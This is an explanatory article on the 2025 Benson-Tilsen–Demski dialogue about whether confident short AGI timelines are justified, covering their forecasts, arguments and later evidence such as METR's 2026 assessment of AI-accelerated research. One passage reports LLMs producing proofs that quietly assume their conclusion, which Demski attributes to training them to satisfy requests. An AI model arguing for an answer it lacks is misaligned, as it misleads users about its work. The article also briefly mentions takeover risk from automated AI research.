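# "Do confident short timelines make sense?": the 2025 dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski

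## How the dialogue came about and what each side believed

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a long written dialogue between two AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, about how soon a dangerously capable AI is likely to arrive. They published it on 15 July 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long argued about AI risk. A "timeline" there is a forecast of when such an AI will arrive, given as probabilities over dates, and a short timeline puts much of the probability in the next few years. Demski began the dialogue thinking there was a roughly even chance of such an AI by 2029. Benson-Tilsen thought the chance was a few per cent at most, and wanted to know what Demski had seen that could justify a much higher estimate. Both think that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone, and the dialogue ends with a call to stop the research altogether.

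### The two authors

Benson-Tilsen and Demski had both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spent years studying in theory how a very capable AI would reason and whether anyone could keep it safe. Benson-Tilsen joined in June 2017, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. He worked on, among other things, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements) and decision-making that stays stable when an agent reflects on it. Mother Jones (2026) reported that after seven years he concluded that neither he nor anyone else is currently smart enough to solve the problem of AI safety. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which advocates editing the genes of human embryos in the hope that some of the resulting people will be smart enough to solve it.

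Demski's field is "agent foundations", the theory of what an agent is and how it should reason. According to MATS's page *Abram Demski*, Demski's best-known work is "Embedded Agency", written with Scott Garrabrant. MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team in 2024 as part of a change of strategy. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski announced a plan to keep working independently on tiling agents, the problem of under what conditions an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. Demski also thought that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research by cutting off feedback, and hoped to hold more research calls in public.

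### The systems in dispute, and what to call them

The argument is mostly about large language models, or LLMs. An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further, and two kinds of further training come up repeatedly in the dialogue.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an LLM's answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and developers train the LLM to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, which Demski writes as RLVF) uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, so it needs no human judge. In Demski's rough account, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and the developers keep the chains that led to good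 answers and train the model to reason that way more generally. This produced the "reasoning models", beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.

Whether any of these systems counts as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was in dispute. Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) defines AGI as something that has very large effects on the world by the same sort of route as humanity does. Humans figure out how to figure things out, use those methods to figure out much more, and become able to build powerful artifacts. Because the route is part of the definition, Benson-Tilsen would not apply the term to a narrow program that searched through configurations of atoms and discovered how to manufacture with atomic precision, though such a program might also threaten everyone's existence.

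Demski used "AGI" for the fairly general AI of 2025 and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a dangerous future AI that can do almost anything better than humans. Benson-Tilsen called this choice of words "very very stupid" because half of what they were arguing about was whether current systems are generally intelligent. He suggested "LP25", for "learning programs in 2025", as a neutral name. Demski accepted it but said that LLMs are enormously more general than every earlier kind of AI on any scale from narrow to general. He kept using "ASI" for the future AI.

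So when the two exchange probabilities, one is usually forecasting AGI in the strong sense and the other ASI. Demski substituted one term for the other when replying to Benson-Tilsen's premises, and described the translation as "not totally safe" but probably good enough. That seems right for comparing forecasts. The difference could matter more when judging whether the event has happened, because Demski defines it by what a system can do and Benson-Tilsen defines it partly by how the system gains that ability.

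### Where each of them started

Benson-Tilsen's forecast was on record by 9 July 2023. He gave it reluctantly. A bare probability, he thought, encourages people to copy one another, and it lumps together things he had models of with things he had no idea about, such as how many people will be doing original research in fifteen years. He called the results "butt-numbers":

- 3% to 10% for AGI in the next 10 to 15 years or so;
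- 40% to 45% for the 45 or so years after that;
- a median of about 2075, with a long tail beyond it.

He would have made the first figure even lower if he had not allowed for his model of the situation being wrong. He favored later dates mainly because humanity seemed to lack some of the ideas it would need. LLMs had not changed his mind much, because he thought people had missed part of the lesson from them, which was that writing as LLMs do may take less general intelligence than everyone assumed.

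Benson-Tilsen used his forecast to support his complaint that people working to reduce the risk put too much of their effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Part of his argument holds even if the consensus about dates is exactly right. Suppose every funder uses the same correct ranking of projects, pays for the top few, and never checks what the others have already paid for. The top projects are those that help within ten years, so they get more money than they can use, while a project that would help in thirty years gets nothing. He added that if AGI came within five years, nobody would have solved the safety problem by then, so people with no way to help in that case would do better to work on something that would help in twenty or fifty years. Making humans more intelligent was one of his two main suggestions.

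Benson-Tilsen published his forecast more than a year before founding the genomics project, which counts against the suspicion that he favors a long timeline to justify the project. A reader might suspect this because the project has to wait for children to grow up, so it only makes sense if AGI is decades away. His forecast also hasn't changed much. Mother Jones gives his 2026 odds of AGI by 2050 as about 20%, and spreading his 2023 figures evenly over their periods gives between 14% and 27%.

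Demski's starting point was much less settled, and Demski was candid about it. For several years the estimate had depended on whoever Demski had talked to last. After a conversation with Benson-Tilsen or with Sam Eisenstat, another researcher from the MIRI circle, Demski's median time to superintelligence was a matter of decades. After one with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, it was a single-digit number of years. This is close to what Benson-Tilsen had worried about in 2023, when he wrote that many people were deferring to one another's beliefs and "vibes" about AGI. (He had thanked Demski, Eisenstat and Kokotajlo in that same post for related conversations.)

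Demski's timelines fluctuated but were getting shorter on average, and two things had recently shortened them further. The first was the release of o1, which persuaded him that the leading labs could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. The second was AI 2027, which Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), described as a branching story backed by numerical forecasts in its appendices. It convinced Demski that LLMs need not improve evenly at everything to be on course for superintelligence.

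### How they made it

The exchange began as a video call. A few other people attended, and at least two of them made arguments that Demski later took up in writing. Benson-Tilsen botched the recording and lost the beginning and the last third. Demski can't be heard until more than thirteen minutes into the surviving video.

Benson-Tilsen was unsatisfied after the call because he still could not see how Demski, or anyone else, got from the evidence to confidence in short timelines. He told Demski something like "argue or update", and Demski took this as a chance to find out whether his short timeline would hold up against a sceptic's objections or was just another opinion borrowed from other people. After some email, they switched to writing the dialogue in turns.

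The dialogue took weeks, including a gap of a few weeks in the middle. Demski read and answered long messages a piece at a time, and once posted part of a reply with a warning that the rest might take another week. At the end, both complained that the threads were hard to keep separate. Each position is harder to work out from the text because some replies are first reactions, written before the person replying had finished reading the message. Demski marked the final long reply as a considered one, so it deserves more weight than the earlier ones.

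### The probabilities

Demski gave three different estimates. Benson-Tilsen opens by reporting, as he understood it, that Demski gives around 50% to "fast unbounded recursively self-improving general intelligence by 2029". For most of the dialogue, he argues against a different figure, 60% for AGI by 2030. Demski's considered reply ends at "something like 30%" for an intelligence explosion before 2030, down from "my earlier 50%". In the comments, Demski acknowledged having stated all three. The drop to 30% is a real change of mind, but the first two estimates are roughly consistent, because going from 50% to 60% in one more year means a 20% chance in that year if nothing has happened yet, which is close to the yearly rate that the 50% already implied.

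Benson-Tilsen's numbers are harder to compare with each other. In the dialogue, he puts the chance that the current work of OpenAI and similar companies leads to AGI by 2030 at "<4%", and obviously above 0.1%. The 4% is an upper bound and covers only that route to AGI. In the comments, Demski recalled him treating anything over 1% by the end of 2030 as high confidence in short timelines. Benson-Tilsen was taken aback and replied that his own repeatedly stated probabilities "would be around 1% or .5%", citing the 2023 post as an example. In context, this seems to be the chance of AGI by any route by the end of 2030. The two statements are compatible, since a total of 1% leaves at most 1% for the labs.

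However, neither number appears in the 2023 post. The closest estimate there is 3% to 10% for the period ending somewhere between 2033 and 2038. Spread evenly, that is 0.2% to 1% a year, or about 1% to 6% over the five and a half years from the dialogue to the end of 2030. The 1% is therefore at the bottom of his earlier range, and the 0.5% is below it. Perhaps he expected most of the risk in that first period to come near its end. Or he may have been remembering a yearly rate, since "1% or .5%" a year would match the 2023 range fairly well. Demski took it as a total through 2030, and Benson-Tilsen did not object.

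These figures are easier to compare as annual hazards, meaning the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard *h* stays constant and the total chance over five years is *P*, then (1 − *h*)⁵ = 1 − *P*. For *P* = 60%, 1 − *h* is the fifth root of 0.4, or about 0.83, so *h* is about 17%. The table treats every deadline as five years away, which slightly understates the hazard for the 2029 deadline.

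| Forecast | Constant hazard per year | Years until the total chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Demski, 60% by 2030 | 17% | 4 |
| Demski, 50% by 2029 | 13% | 5 |
| Demski, 30% before 2030 | 7% | 10 |
| Benson-Tilsen, under 4% by 2030 (labs' current work) | under 0.8% | over 85 |
| Benson-Tilsen, 0.5% to 1% by 2030 (any route) | 0.1% to 0.2% | roughly 340 to 690 |

Even after Demski lowered his estimate, the yearly risk it implies is more than eight times Benson-Tilsen's upper limit for the labs, and at least thirty times his figure for all routes. To go from 1% to 30%, someone needs observations that are about 42 times more likely if AGI is coming by 2030 than if it is not. To reach 60%, the observations must be nearly 150 times more likely. This helps explain why Benson-Tilsen kept asking what Demski thought he was missing.

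Neither of them believes in a constant yearly risk, so the last column is not a forecast by either. Benson-Tilsen's yearly risk starts so low that it has to rise for his median to be 2075. His 2023 figures imply between 1.2% and 1.5% a year in the later period. He had also suggested modelling the question with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for the last of several successive events that occur at a steady rate, and here the events would most naturally be missing insights. If AGI needs several of them, the risk is close to zero at first and grows as researchers find them.

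Demski's curve bends the other way, and Benson-Tilsen asked why the forecast did not look more like drawing from an urn with the same 10% chance every year. Demski answered that spending on computing power cannot keep growing rapidly much past 2030, so the yearly chance drops sharply if superintelligence has not arrived by then.

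## Benson-Tilsen's case that key ideas are missing

Benson-Tilsen's estimate of the yearly risk starts close to zero because he thinks general intelligence needs several ideas that nobody has had yet. He felt that Demski kept answering a different claim, so partway through the dialogue he wrote out his view as a numbered argument and asked which step Demski rejected.

### The numbered argument

- Step 1: General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, meaning insights into how learning and thinking work.
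- Step 2: A piece of silicon does not implement these ideas to begin with, just as a pile of steel is not a bridge.
- Step 2.1: So, before we look at any evidence, general intelligence is probably a long way off. People can come up with the ideas given time, but they can't do much in a couple of years.
- Step 3: There is no strong evidence that we have all or most of the ideas.
- Step 4: So we should be fairly uninformed about the date, though what evidence we have points somewhat earlier.
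- Step 5: An uninformed forecast spreads its probability over a long period, which makes it a long timeline.

Benson-Tilsen is talking about ideas as big as probability distributions, universal computation and gradient descent (adjusting a network a little at a time to reduce its errors), which are his examples in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He told Demski that most people never have such an idea in their lives and an "epochal genius" has several. Many of these ideas depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers does not speed up progress much.

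The bridge comparison comes from the same 2023 post, where Benson-Tilsen used it against what he called the "no blockers" intuition, the idea that researchers have removed the known obstacles to AGI, so it could now come at any time. He answered that a bridge does not hold weight just because nothing is stopping it. Kokotajlo had pointed out to him that some things do work unless something gets in the way. For example, people breed animals successfully while understanding very little about what goes on inside them. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders start with genes that evolution has already optimized, while AI developers have no such stock of mental parts. If they were tinkering with digital copies of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner. This reply is weaker against LLMs than against other kinds of AI, because human writing is also a stock of things that minds have optimized.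 How much weaker depends largely on how much of the mind is in the writing, which the two of them also argued about.

### Which prior to start from

Demski accepted step 1 but expected the ideas to be easier to find. He also accepted step 2, but added that steel is much more likely to become a bridge when people are trying to build one. He denied that step 2.1 follows, asking whether a similar argument was supposed to show that bridges are a long way off. On step 3, he pointed out that he can talk to his computer as he would to a human.

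In his closing remarks, Benson-Tilsen granted that a bridge is much more likely, and more likely soon, if people are trying to build one. But before predicting that they will finish in "a few years", he would want to see a proof of concept for the core elements. This makes the argument depend mostly on step 3 and much less on step 2.1.

The argument over step 2.1 continued in the comments. A reader defended the step by saying that for most of the time when there were no bridges, bridges were a long way off. Demski answered that this depends on what goes into the prior, the probability you assign before considering the evidence. If you start from physics alone, steel beams almost never form a bridge, but almost everything else people commonly have today is just as improbable. Before getting to AI, you would have to account for many other facts, such as living on a planet with intelligent life,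 a few centuries after an industrial revolution and a few decades into a computing one. Demski worried that people could move facts back and forth between the prior and the evidence until his own reasons counted as neither.

Benson-Tilsen then amended the comparison, saying that "you, a mind with understanding and agency" cannot put beams together into a bridge without understanding load and steel. Demski thought this made more sense, but said that people who have gone to the trouble of collecting steel beams can usually build the bridge. He compared his own short-timeline picture to an architect who throws in so many beams that the pile sticks out of the water and you can drive across it, with no guarantee of safety. He asked whether Benson-Tilsen was picturing someone who tries to build a bridge without even an intuitive understanding of gravity. Benson-Tilsen said that was closer to his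 guess, and that Demski's pile would collapse the first time you drove a truck over it.

Demski seems to be right about step 2.1, but the argument can do without it. A harder question is how long a timeline steps 4 and 5 support. One standard way to model ignorance is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, usually taken as the start of AI research, *n* was 69 in 2025, so the chance for the next five years was 5/75, or about 7%. That is far below Demski's 30%, but more than six times even the top of Benson-Tilsen's range of 0.5% to 1%. So ignorance alone does not justify Benson-Tilsen's estimate. He also needs a fairly strong version of step 1, in which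 so many ideas are missing that people are very unlikely to find them all by 2030.

### Why doing more tasks might not lead to new ideas

Benson-Tilsen opened the dialogue by reconstructing the argument he thinks most people with short timelines are making. The argument is that AI systems keep learning to do new tasks, and although they may still do much worse at truly novel ones, current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too. He called this an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise, and suggested several premises that might complete it. The tasks AI learns might be getting gradually more novel, in a trend that will continue. AI might not need to be creative, because uncreative AI could help human researchers invent creative AI. Or current AI might already be fully creative. Each premise needs a different defense. For the first, he asked what justifies expecting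 the trend to continue, and requested that people not just say "obviously".

Benson-Tilsen compared the induction to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and concluding that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. People did later build much more powerful vehicles, but they had to invent other technologies first. On this view, technology as a whole improves steadily because people keep finding new ideas as the old ones run out, so the steady improvement is weak evidence of how far any one set of ideas will go. Demski broadly agreed but doubted that this applied to AI, where he thinks the choice of method has mattered less than how well people carry it out. He claimed that genetic algorithms, which mutate and select programs, do about as well as deep learning when given similar amounts of ingenuity and computing power.

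Demski pictured water rising behind a dam. For a long time it was under an inch deep, and now it is several feet deep. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was alarming, but he attributed the fast rise to a second dam upstream, whose gate was raised first a bit and then all the way. That gate can't go any higher, he argued. The upstream water represents human data, which LLMs distill. He allowed that other tributaries have their own dams, and he did not know how many there were or when they would open. Demski replied that the water from the upstream dam was nowhere near finished rushing in.

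Benson-Tilsen uses "missing update" for a lesson he thinks people failed to draw from LLMs, that what LLMs do takes less general intelligence than everyone had assumed. In Bayesian terms, an observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Fluent writing used to be strong evidence of general intelligence because nobody knew another way to produce it. Now training a network on far more text than a person could ever read also produces it, so fluent writing is likely with or without general intelligence and is much weaker evidence for it.

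His example is category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. If a person talks sensibly about it, you can infer that they have a feel for the objects and would recognize them in a new setting, but you can't infer the same about an LLM. He later added a comparison with search engines. If you ignore where the text comes from, a computer that couldn't write a poem before seems able to produce one as good as Billy Collins's after a few keystrokes.

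Demski agreed with "something like this". He had expected conversation this fluent to come with much more "actual understanding". But his alternative explanation was that LLMs are like the first cars or airplanes, and the rest will come later. He had also become more skeptical that progress in AI needs big, once-a-century insights, because simply making systems bigger had worked better than he expected. This is a good reply, because if we should learn from how little general intelligence these tasks turned out to need, the same goes for how few new ideas it took to build something that does them.

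### What training leaves out

Benson-Tilsen gave two reasons to think that training an LLM misses something important. One concerns how long feedback takes to arrive. Suppose a small genetic change alters how a brain learns, and the benefit appears only after twenty years of development. Natural selection will still favor the change, because selection acts on how the whole organism fares, whether the change helps with thoughts that take half a second or five years. In AI training, most feedback comes from single tasks that are very short by comparison, and researchers choose their methods mostly by looking at small training runs. He therefore expects AI research to find the easy improvements and miss the rest, which gives systems a strange mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Benchmarks have the same bias, because a good benchmark task is short and easy to score. But he also thinks quick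 feedback is a huge advantage, and expects people to make AGI about a million times faster than evolution did. Demski agreed with all of this, so it doesn't explain their disagreement.

They did disagree about the other reason, which is that people don't write down most of their thinking. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, described how they made discoveries, but nearly all others publish only a cleaned-up result. That result leaves out the many small failed ideas, including those a mathematician drops before noticing them, so a model trained on the text gets only "these leaps". Demski granted that a bigger LLM would not start predicting authors by simulating their brains, but he still expected "more of the same" to be enough, and flagged this as a probable crux.

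The argument from unwritten thinking is strongest for a model that only imitates text. With RLVR, a model makes its own false starts and learns from what works. Using theorem-proving as an example, Demski supposed that Benson-Tilsen imagined an LLM improving by, in effect, memorizing how to prove more theorems. Demski expected that at some point it would have to invent new abstractions in its chain of reasoning to keep improving.

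### Originary ideas

Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs mostly lack the ability to have ideas "originarily", which means forming an idea yourself instead of copying it, even if the idea isn't new to the world. Children, for example, learn to think about chairs largely on their own, and then attach the word "chair" to the concept they already have. He thinks nearly all children form ideas this way, and wrote in a comment on the Alignment Forum that people don't appreciate how much a child does in constructing its own world.

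It is hard to test whether an LLM can invent concepts, because it has read about almost everything. You could delete a concept from the training data and see whether the model reinvents it. Benson-Tilsen had used angular momentum as an example, but later decided the example was confused. People had worked on angular momentum in detail well before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, which textbooks now use to define it, so it is unclear whether you should delete the cross product too. He also said he would not be very surprised if a model soon passed another commenter's version of the test.

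The dialogue's closest thing to such a test is an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. They trained LLMs further on scattered pieces of evidence and checked whether the models could state the fact behind them. In one task, the training data gave only the distances between known cities and a city with a made-up label. The model could then identify the unknown city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without being shown the distances again or reasoning step by step. In another task, the training data gave only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write out its definition. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure was complex.

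Demski, who had talked to the author instead of reading the paper, thought it showed that LLMs are "a little bit creative, rather than zero creative". Benson-Tilsen thought it showed a model attaching a new label to something it already had, which in the case of the chair is the unimportant part. He seems to be right about the Paris task, since the model already knew a great deal about Paris. But the model didn't copy the answer, because no single training example contained it. It used old concepts to reach a new conclusion, so Demski and Benson-Tilsen were each partly right.

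Demski felt Benson-Tilsen's reply was like a "god of the gaps" argument, which credits God with whatever science has not yet explained. In the same way, people can keep redefining "creativity" as whatever AI cannot yet do, then treat the latest gap as fundamental. Benson-Tilsen did not accept this and suggested that Demski had misunderstood the paper. The usual protection against this kind of redefinition is to say in advance what would count, and Benson-Tilsen had reluctantly done so.

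### Two predictions, and what has happened since

Demski asked him for concrete predictions. Benson-Tilsen said this was "kind of an annoying and bad question" if people used it to avoid engaging with a claim that is hard to make precise, but he answered it anyway. LLMs probably would not do these things "in the next few years":

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as the ones human mathematicians come up with;
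- do insightful science on their own.

A third prediction was about learning from much less data. He had first listed the predictions in a comment under *Views on when AGI comes*, in a thread that cites a discussion from late December 2024, so they are no older than that. If the "few years" are counted from the dialogue in July 2025, they end around 2028. The predictions can't be confirmed before then, but they could already have failed.

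In the same thread, he said he expected AI to do very impressive things on "highly algebraic" problems, which seems to mean, roughly, problems you can grind through once you have the right concepts. The hard part would be coming up with many concepts for understanding the material, then studying those concepts, and so on. He admitted that he could not always tell how much of a given problem was algebraic.

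A reader of the dialogue was surprised that nobody had mentioned AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind had announced in May 2025. In AlphaEvolve, an LLM proposes changes to a program, a computer scores the results, and the LLM then changes the best programs again. It found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications and improved on known solutions to some packing problems. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of the improvements came from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness". The reader didn't think so, and Benson-Tilsen concluded that AlphaEvolve was not very relevant. Demski also found it unsurprising and had never expected it to meet Benson-Tilsen's bar.

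In December 2025 or later, another reader returned to the thread and asked whether AI solutions to unsolved problems, including two posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had changed his mind. "Very little / hard to evaluate," replied Benson-Tilsen, who had not evaluated the results. He said he tried not to talk about AI "doing math research", because that covers very different activities, and proving something new is a lower bar than inventing a concept that other people want to use. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians started taking lots of concepts from LLMs' reasoning and building theory on them. But he added that it would not be "mindblowing" if even this turned out not to be much of a step toward general intelligence.

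He made the same distinction again in another long LessWrong exchange in spring 2026. He argued that skilled performance is good evidence of general intelligence in humans, because their general intelligence produces it, but that LLMs get most of their performance by copying it from people, and the rest is less general. When someone argued that his way of thinking should lose some credit for not predicting how little it took to make LLMs, he agreed that it should, slightly. He put the chance of AGI within five or ten years at about 5%, and said he would have put it under 2% a decade or two earlier.

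A test called First Proof bears more directly on what an AI can do on its own. It consists of ten research-level problems that expert mathematicians had solved as steps in their own work. They withheld the answers so that a model could not copy them. AI systems solved most of the problems without human help within a week of their release.

This is evidence against the idea that LLMs only memorize proofs, and it fits Demski's expectation that LLMs would keep getting better at proving theorems. But people chose the problems, and proving an intermediate result may take only laborious, routine work once someone has the right concepts. Benson-Tilsen could call most of this work algebraic without changing his view.

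Whether the second prediction has failed depends on what he meant by "insightful", which he never said. If mathematics counts as science, solving a research problem unaided comes close to meeting his standard, and an unaided proof built on a completely new construction meets it on any ordinary reading. He could still say that he meant the empirical sciences.

The first prediction is harder to refute because doing so would take many concepts, and even an original proof supplies a few at most. It is also unclear whether a construction that an AI builds for one proof counts as a "concept" in Benson-Tilsen's sense. The case for counting it is stronger if mathematicians start using it on other problems.

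## Demski's case for an early arrival, and the fall to 30%

Demski opened with an argument that he soon gave up. It ranked LLMs by the level of schooling their writing suggested:

- GPT-1 (June 2018): elementary school;
- GPT-2 (February 2019): middle school;
- GPT-3 (June 2020): high school;
- GPT-4 (March 2023): undergraduate, in every subject at once;
- Claude 3 Opus (March 2024): graduate school, in every subject at once.

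Demski thought that if AI kept improving at this pace, it would soon pass the best humans in every field, and that it would be an odd coincidence if it stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that LLMs could easily stall somewhere in the human range because they learn mostly from what people have written. Demski agreed that this invalidated his argument, "at least as written".

Demski still had some sympathy for the picture, though. Later in the dialogue he brought up a similar graph and said he intuitively expected AI in 2027 to resemble a smart PhD student about as much as GPT-4 resembled a smart high-schooler. Benson-Tilsen called the graph "utterly wrong", saying it holds on some dimensions but fails on others that matter more. Demski agreed that those other dimensions are important, so the graph carries little weight.

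### Raising the ceiling

Demski's better argument is that human-level data limits only one way of training an LLM, and that developers have already moved past it twice. A model that only imitates text can become, at best, as good as what people can produce in large amounts. With RLHF, the limit is the best answer that people can recognize, which is often easier than writing one. In practice the limit is lower, because the reward model matches human judgment only partly and people often judge in a hurry. With RLVR, the limit is what a computer can check, which includes performance far above human level.

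Demski asked what to expect from the next four years if the last four had brought two such changes.

This answers the objection about human data, but a high ceiling doesn't show how quickly LLMs will rise towards it. RLVR also trains a model directly only on tasks with checkable answers, and Demski was relying on "some amount of generalization" to everything else. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of AI capability started rising faster at around the time the reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have had the same speed-up.

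### The two closures

TJ, an attendee of the original call, suggested that such methods might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. An LLM can memorize nearly all of that knowledge, use its chain of reasoning to combine it, and then combine the results. Demski thought a system that got this far would beat every human expert at answering questions that don't require creativity, and would arguably already be quite dangerous.

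He then proposed a higher ceiling, the "inductive closure". It also includes whatever can be inferred by generalizing from examples, everything that can be deduced from that, further generalizations from the results, and so on. He got this idea from *Connecting the Dots*, in which models output facts that no single training example contained.

A reader objected that the deductive closure of the axioms of set theory would contain every provable mathematical statement, and doubted that even a superintelligence could derive them all. With unlimited computing power, however, an existing program could do so by trying every possible proof in turn. Demski conceded the point and said he should have put computational bounds on the closure.

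A bounded closure holds only what a system can work out with the time and hardware it has. How much it can work out depends on how well it picks which combinations to try, which is close to the ability Benson-Tilsen says LLMs lack. Errors would also build up in the inductive closure over repeated rounds unless something caught them, because a generalization can be false even when every example behind it is true.

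Demski did not think the LLMs of 2025 were near either closure. They explained category theory well but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, they usually assumed what they were supposed to prove, and newer versions only made the error harder to spot. He compared them to students who have memorized the textbook without doing the exercises. He guessed that the bad proofs came mainly from training models to satisfy the request, which taught them to argue for an answer instead of admitting they had none. Better training could fix that. The First Proof results suggest he was right that such errors were not permanent, whatever caused them.

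### Learning from less data

Benson-Tilsen had also pointed out that LLMs need far more data than people do. Demski used to think this showed a basic weakness in the transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs. If transformers couldn't represent human concepts, they would have to memorize many cases where a person needs one generalization. He changed his mind after reading about the BabyLM Challenge.

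BabyLM is a yearly competition to train a language model on no more text than a child might encounter. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while LLMs typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more and still do worse on many tests. By Demski's account, some changes to the architecture and more passes over the same text were enough to reach roughly the level of GPT-2, a result his old view implied was impossible.

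Benson-Tilsen asked, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" Demski answered that GPT-2's level was no surprise given the small budgets, and that a bigger effort might plausibly reach GPT-4's level on a human amount of data. He said the leading labs hadn't tried because using more data was the easier way to improve. His answer is a fair reason to drop the old view, but the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is a guess about an experiment nobody had run.

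The later rounds modestly support Demski's view that there are improvements left to find. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) covered 31 submissions and a new track that combined text with images. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reported that recombining the data in new ways can partly make up for having less of it. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), new architectures and training objectives tended to do best, and letting a small model interact with a "teacher" model also worked well. More computing power did not reliably improve results. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the fourth round, which keeps the two word limits and adds a track for several languages.

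Benson-Tilsen had also predicted that, in the next few years, LLMs probably would not match the performance of current ones with 300 times less training data. He later said that 1,000 or 3,000 times less would have been closer to what he meant. His point was that ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40 would not be enough to train a flagship LLM.

BabyLM can't settle this, because its limit on training data is stricter than his. If LLMs need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as 100 million words, a 300-fold reduction would leave about 330 million to 3.3 billion words, which is 3 to 33 times BabyLM's limit. The prediction is holding up so far, though this is limited evidence. One study in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* tested how well small-data models understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Models trained on up to 100 million tokens (words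 or pieces of words) did better than those trained on up to 10 million, but worse than both children and ordinary LLMs.

Benson-Tilsen called data efficiency "kind of a sideline". He said a GPT-4 trained on only ten times as many books as a well-read person has read would confuse him and probably shorten his timeline somewhat. He said an LLM that came up with interesting concepts on its own would shorten it much more.

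### Automating the research

Following AI 2027, Demski argued that LLMs do not have to overcome all of these weaknesses, only to keep improving at the skills that speed up AI research, mainly programming and working independently on long tasks. Once AI does much of the research, he argued, progress will accelerate and the other abilities can catch up. He expected engineers with less routine work to have more time for creative thinking, so changes as big as RLHF or RLVR would come more and more often.

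He thought this could work even if LLMs had no ideas of their own. In his view, AI researchers have failed for more than fifty years to combine the insights of separate papers into one system. A professor of cognitive architecture, which tries to design a whole mind out of interacting parts, may have a plan that would take generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could try all the neglected ideas and quickly find out which ones work. In the picture of water behind a dam, Demski treated this as a second dam, which would burst in the flood from the first, human data.

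Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thought a large speedup, which he tentatively defined as more than twofold, was unlikely. He argued that having ten times as much free time doesn't give you ten times as many deep ideas. He also denied that the labs were working on the right thing, and questioned whether it would matter if they worked on "not-the-thing 3x faster."

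Demski objected that fields differ in how much they depend on rare insights. A programmer can often make an ordinary algorithm 10 or 100 times faster just by finding several things to improve. AI research also has quick feedback, and Demski didn't think LLMs were running out of possible improvements. He asked why progress in current AI shouldn't be a guide to progress towards superintelligence, then noted that he was more or less restating the whole debate.

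Demski had been inclined to argue that a wave of AI-assisted innovation would come even if current models had no creativity. In his closing thoughts, he conceded that models without creativity might not produce such a wave, depending on what "creative" means. His case may therefore need current models to have some creativity.

### What happened when AI joined the research

By late 2026, these arguments could be compared with measurements. The most direct came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80%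 of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how you analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if you include models from other labs. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

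If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the part due to AI is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. That is slightly below Benson-Tilsen's twofold line, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The speed-up may also have started before the assessment did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

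This is good evidence for the first step of Demski's argument, that LLMs would make the labs faster. It does little to answer Benson-Tilsen's second reply. He had said he was making almost no claim about how fast the labs could do what they were already doing. He would expect them to speed up on well-defined tasks.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

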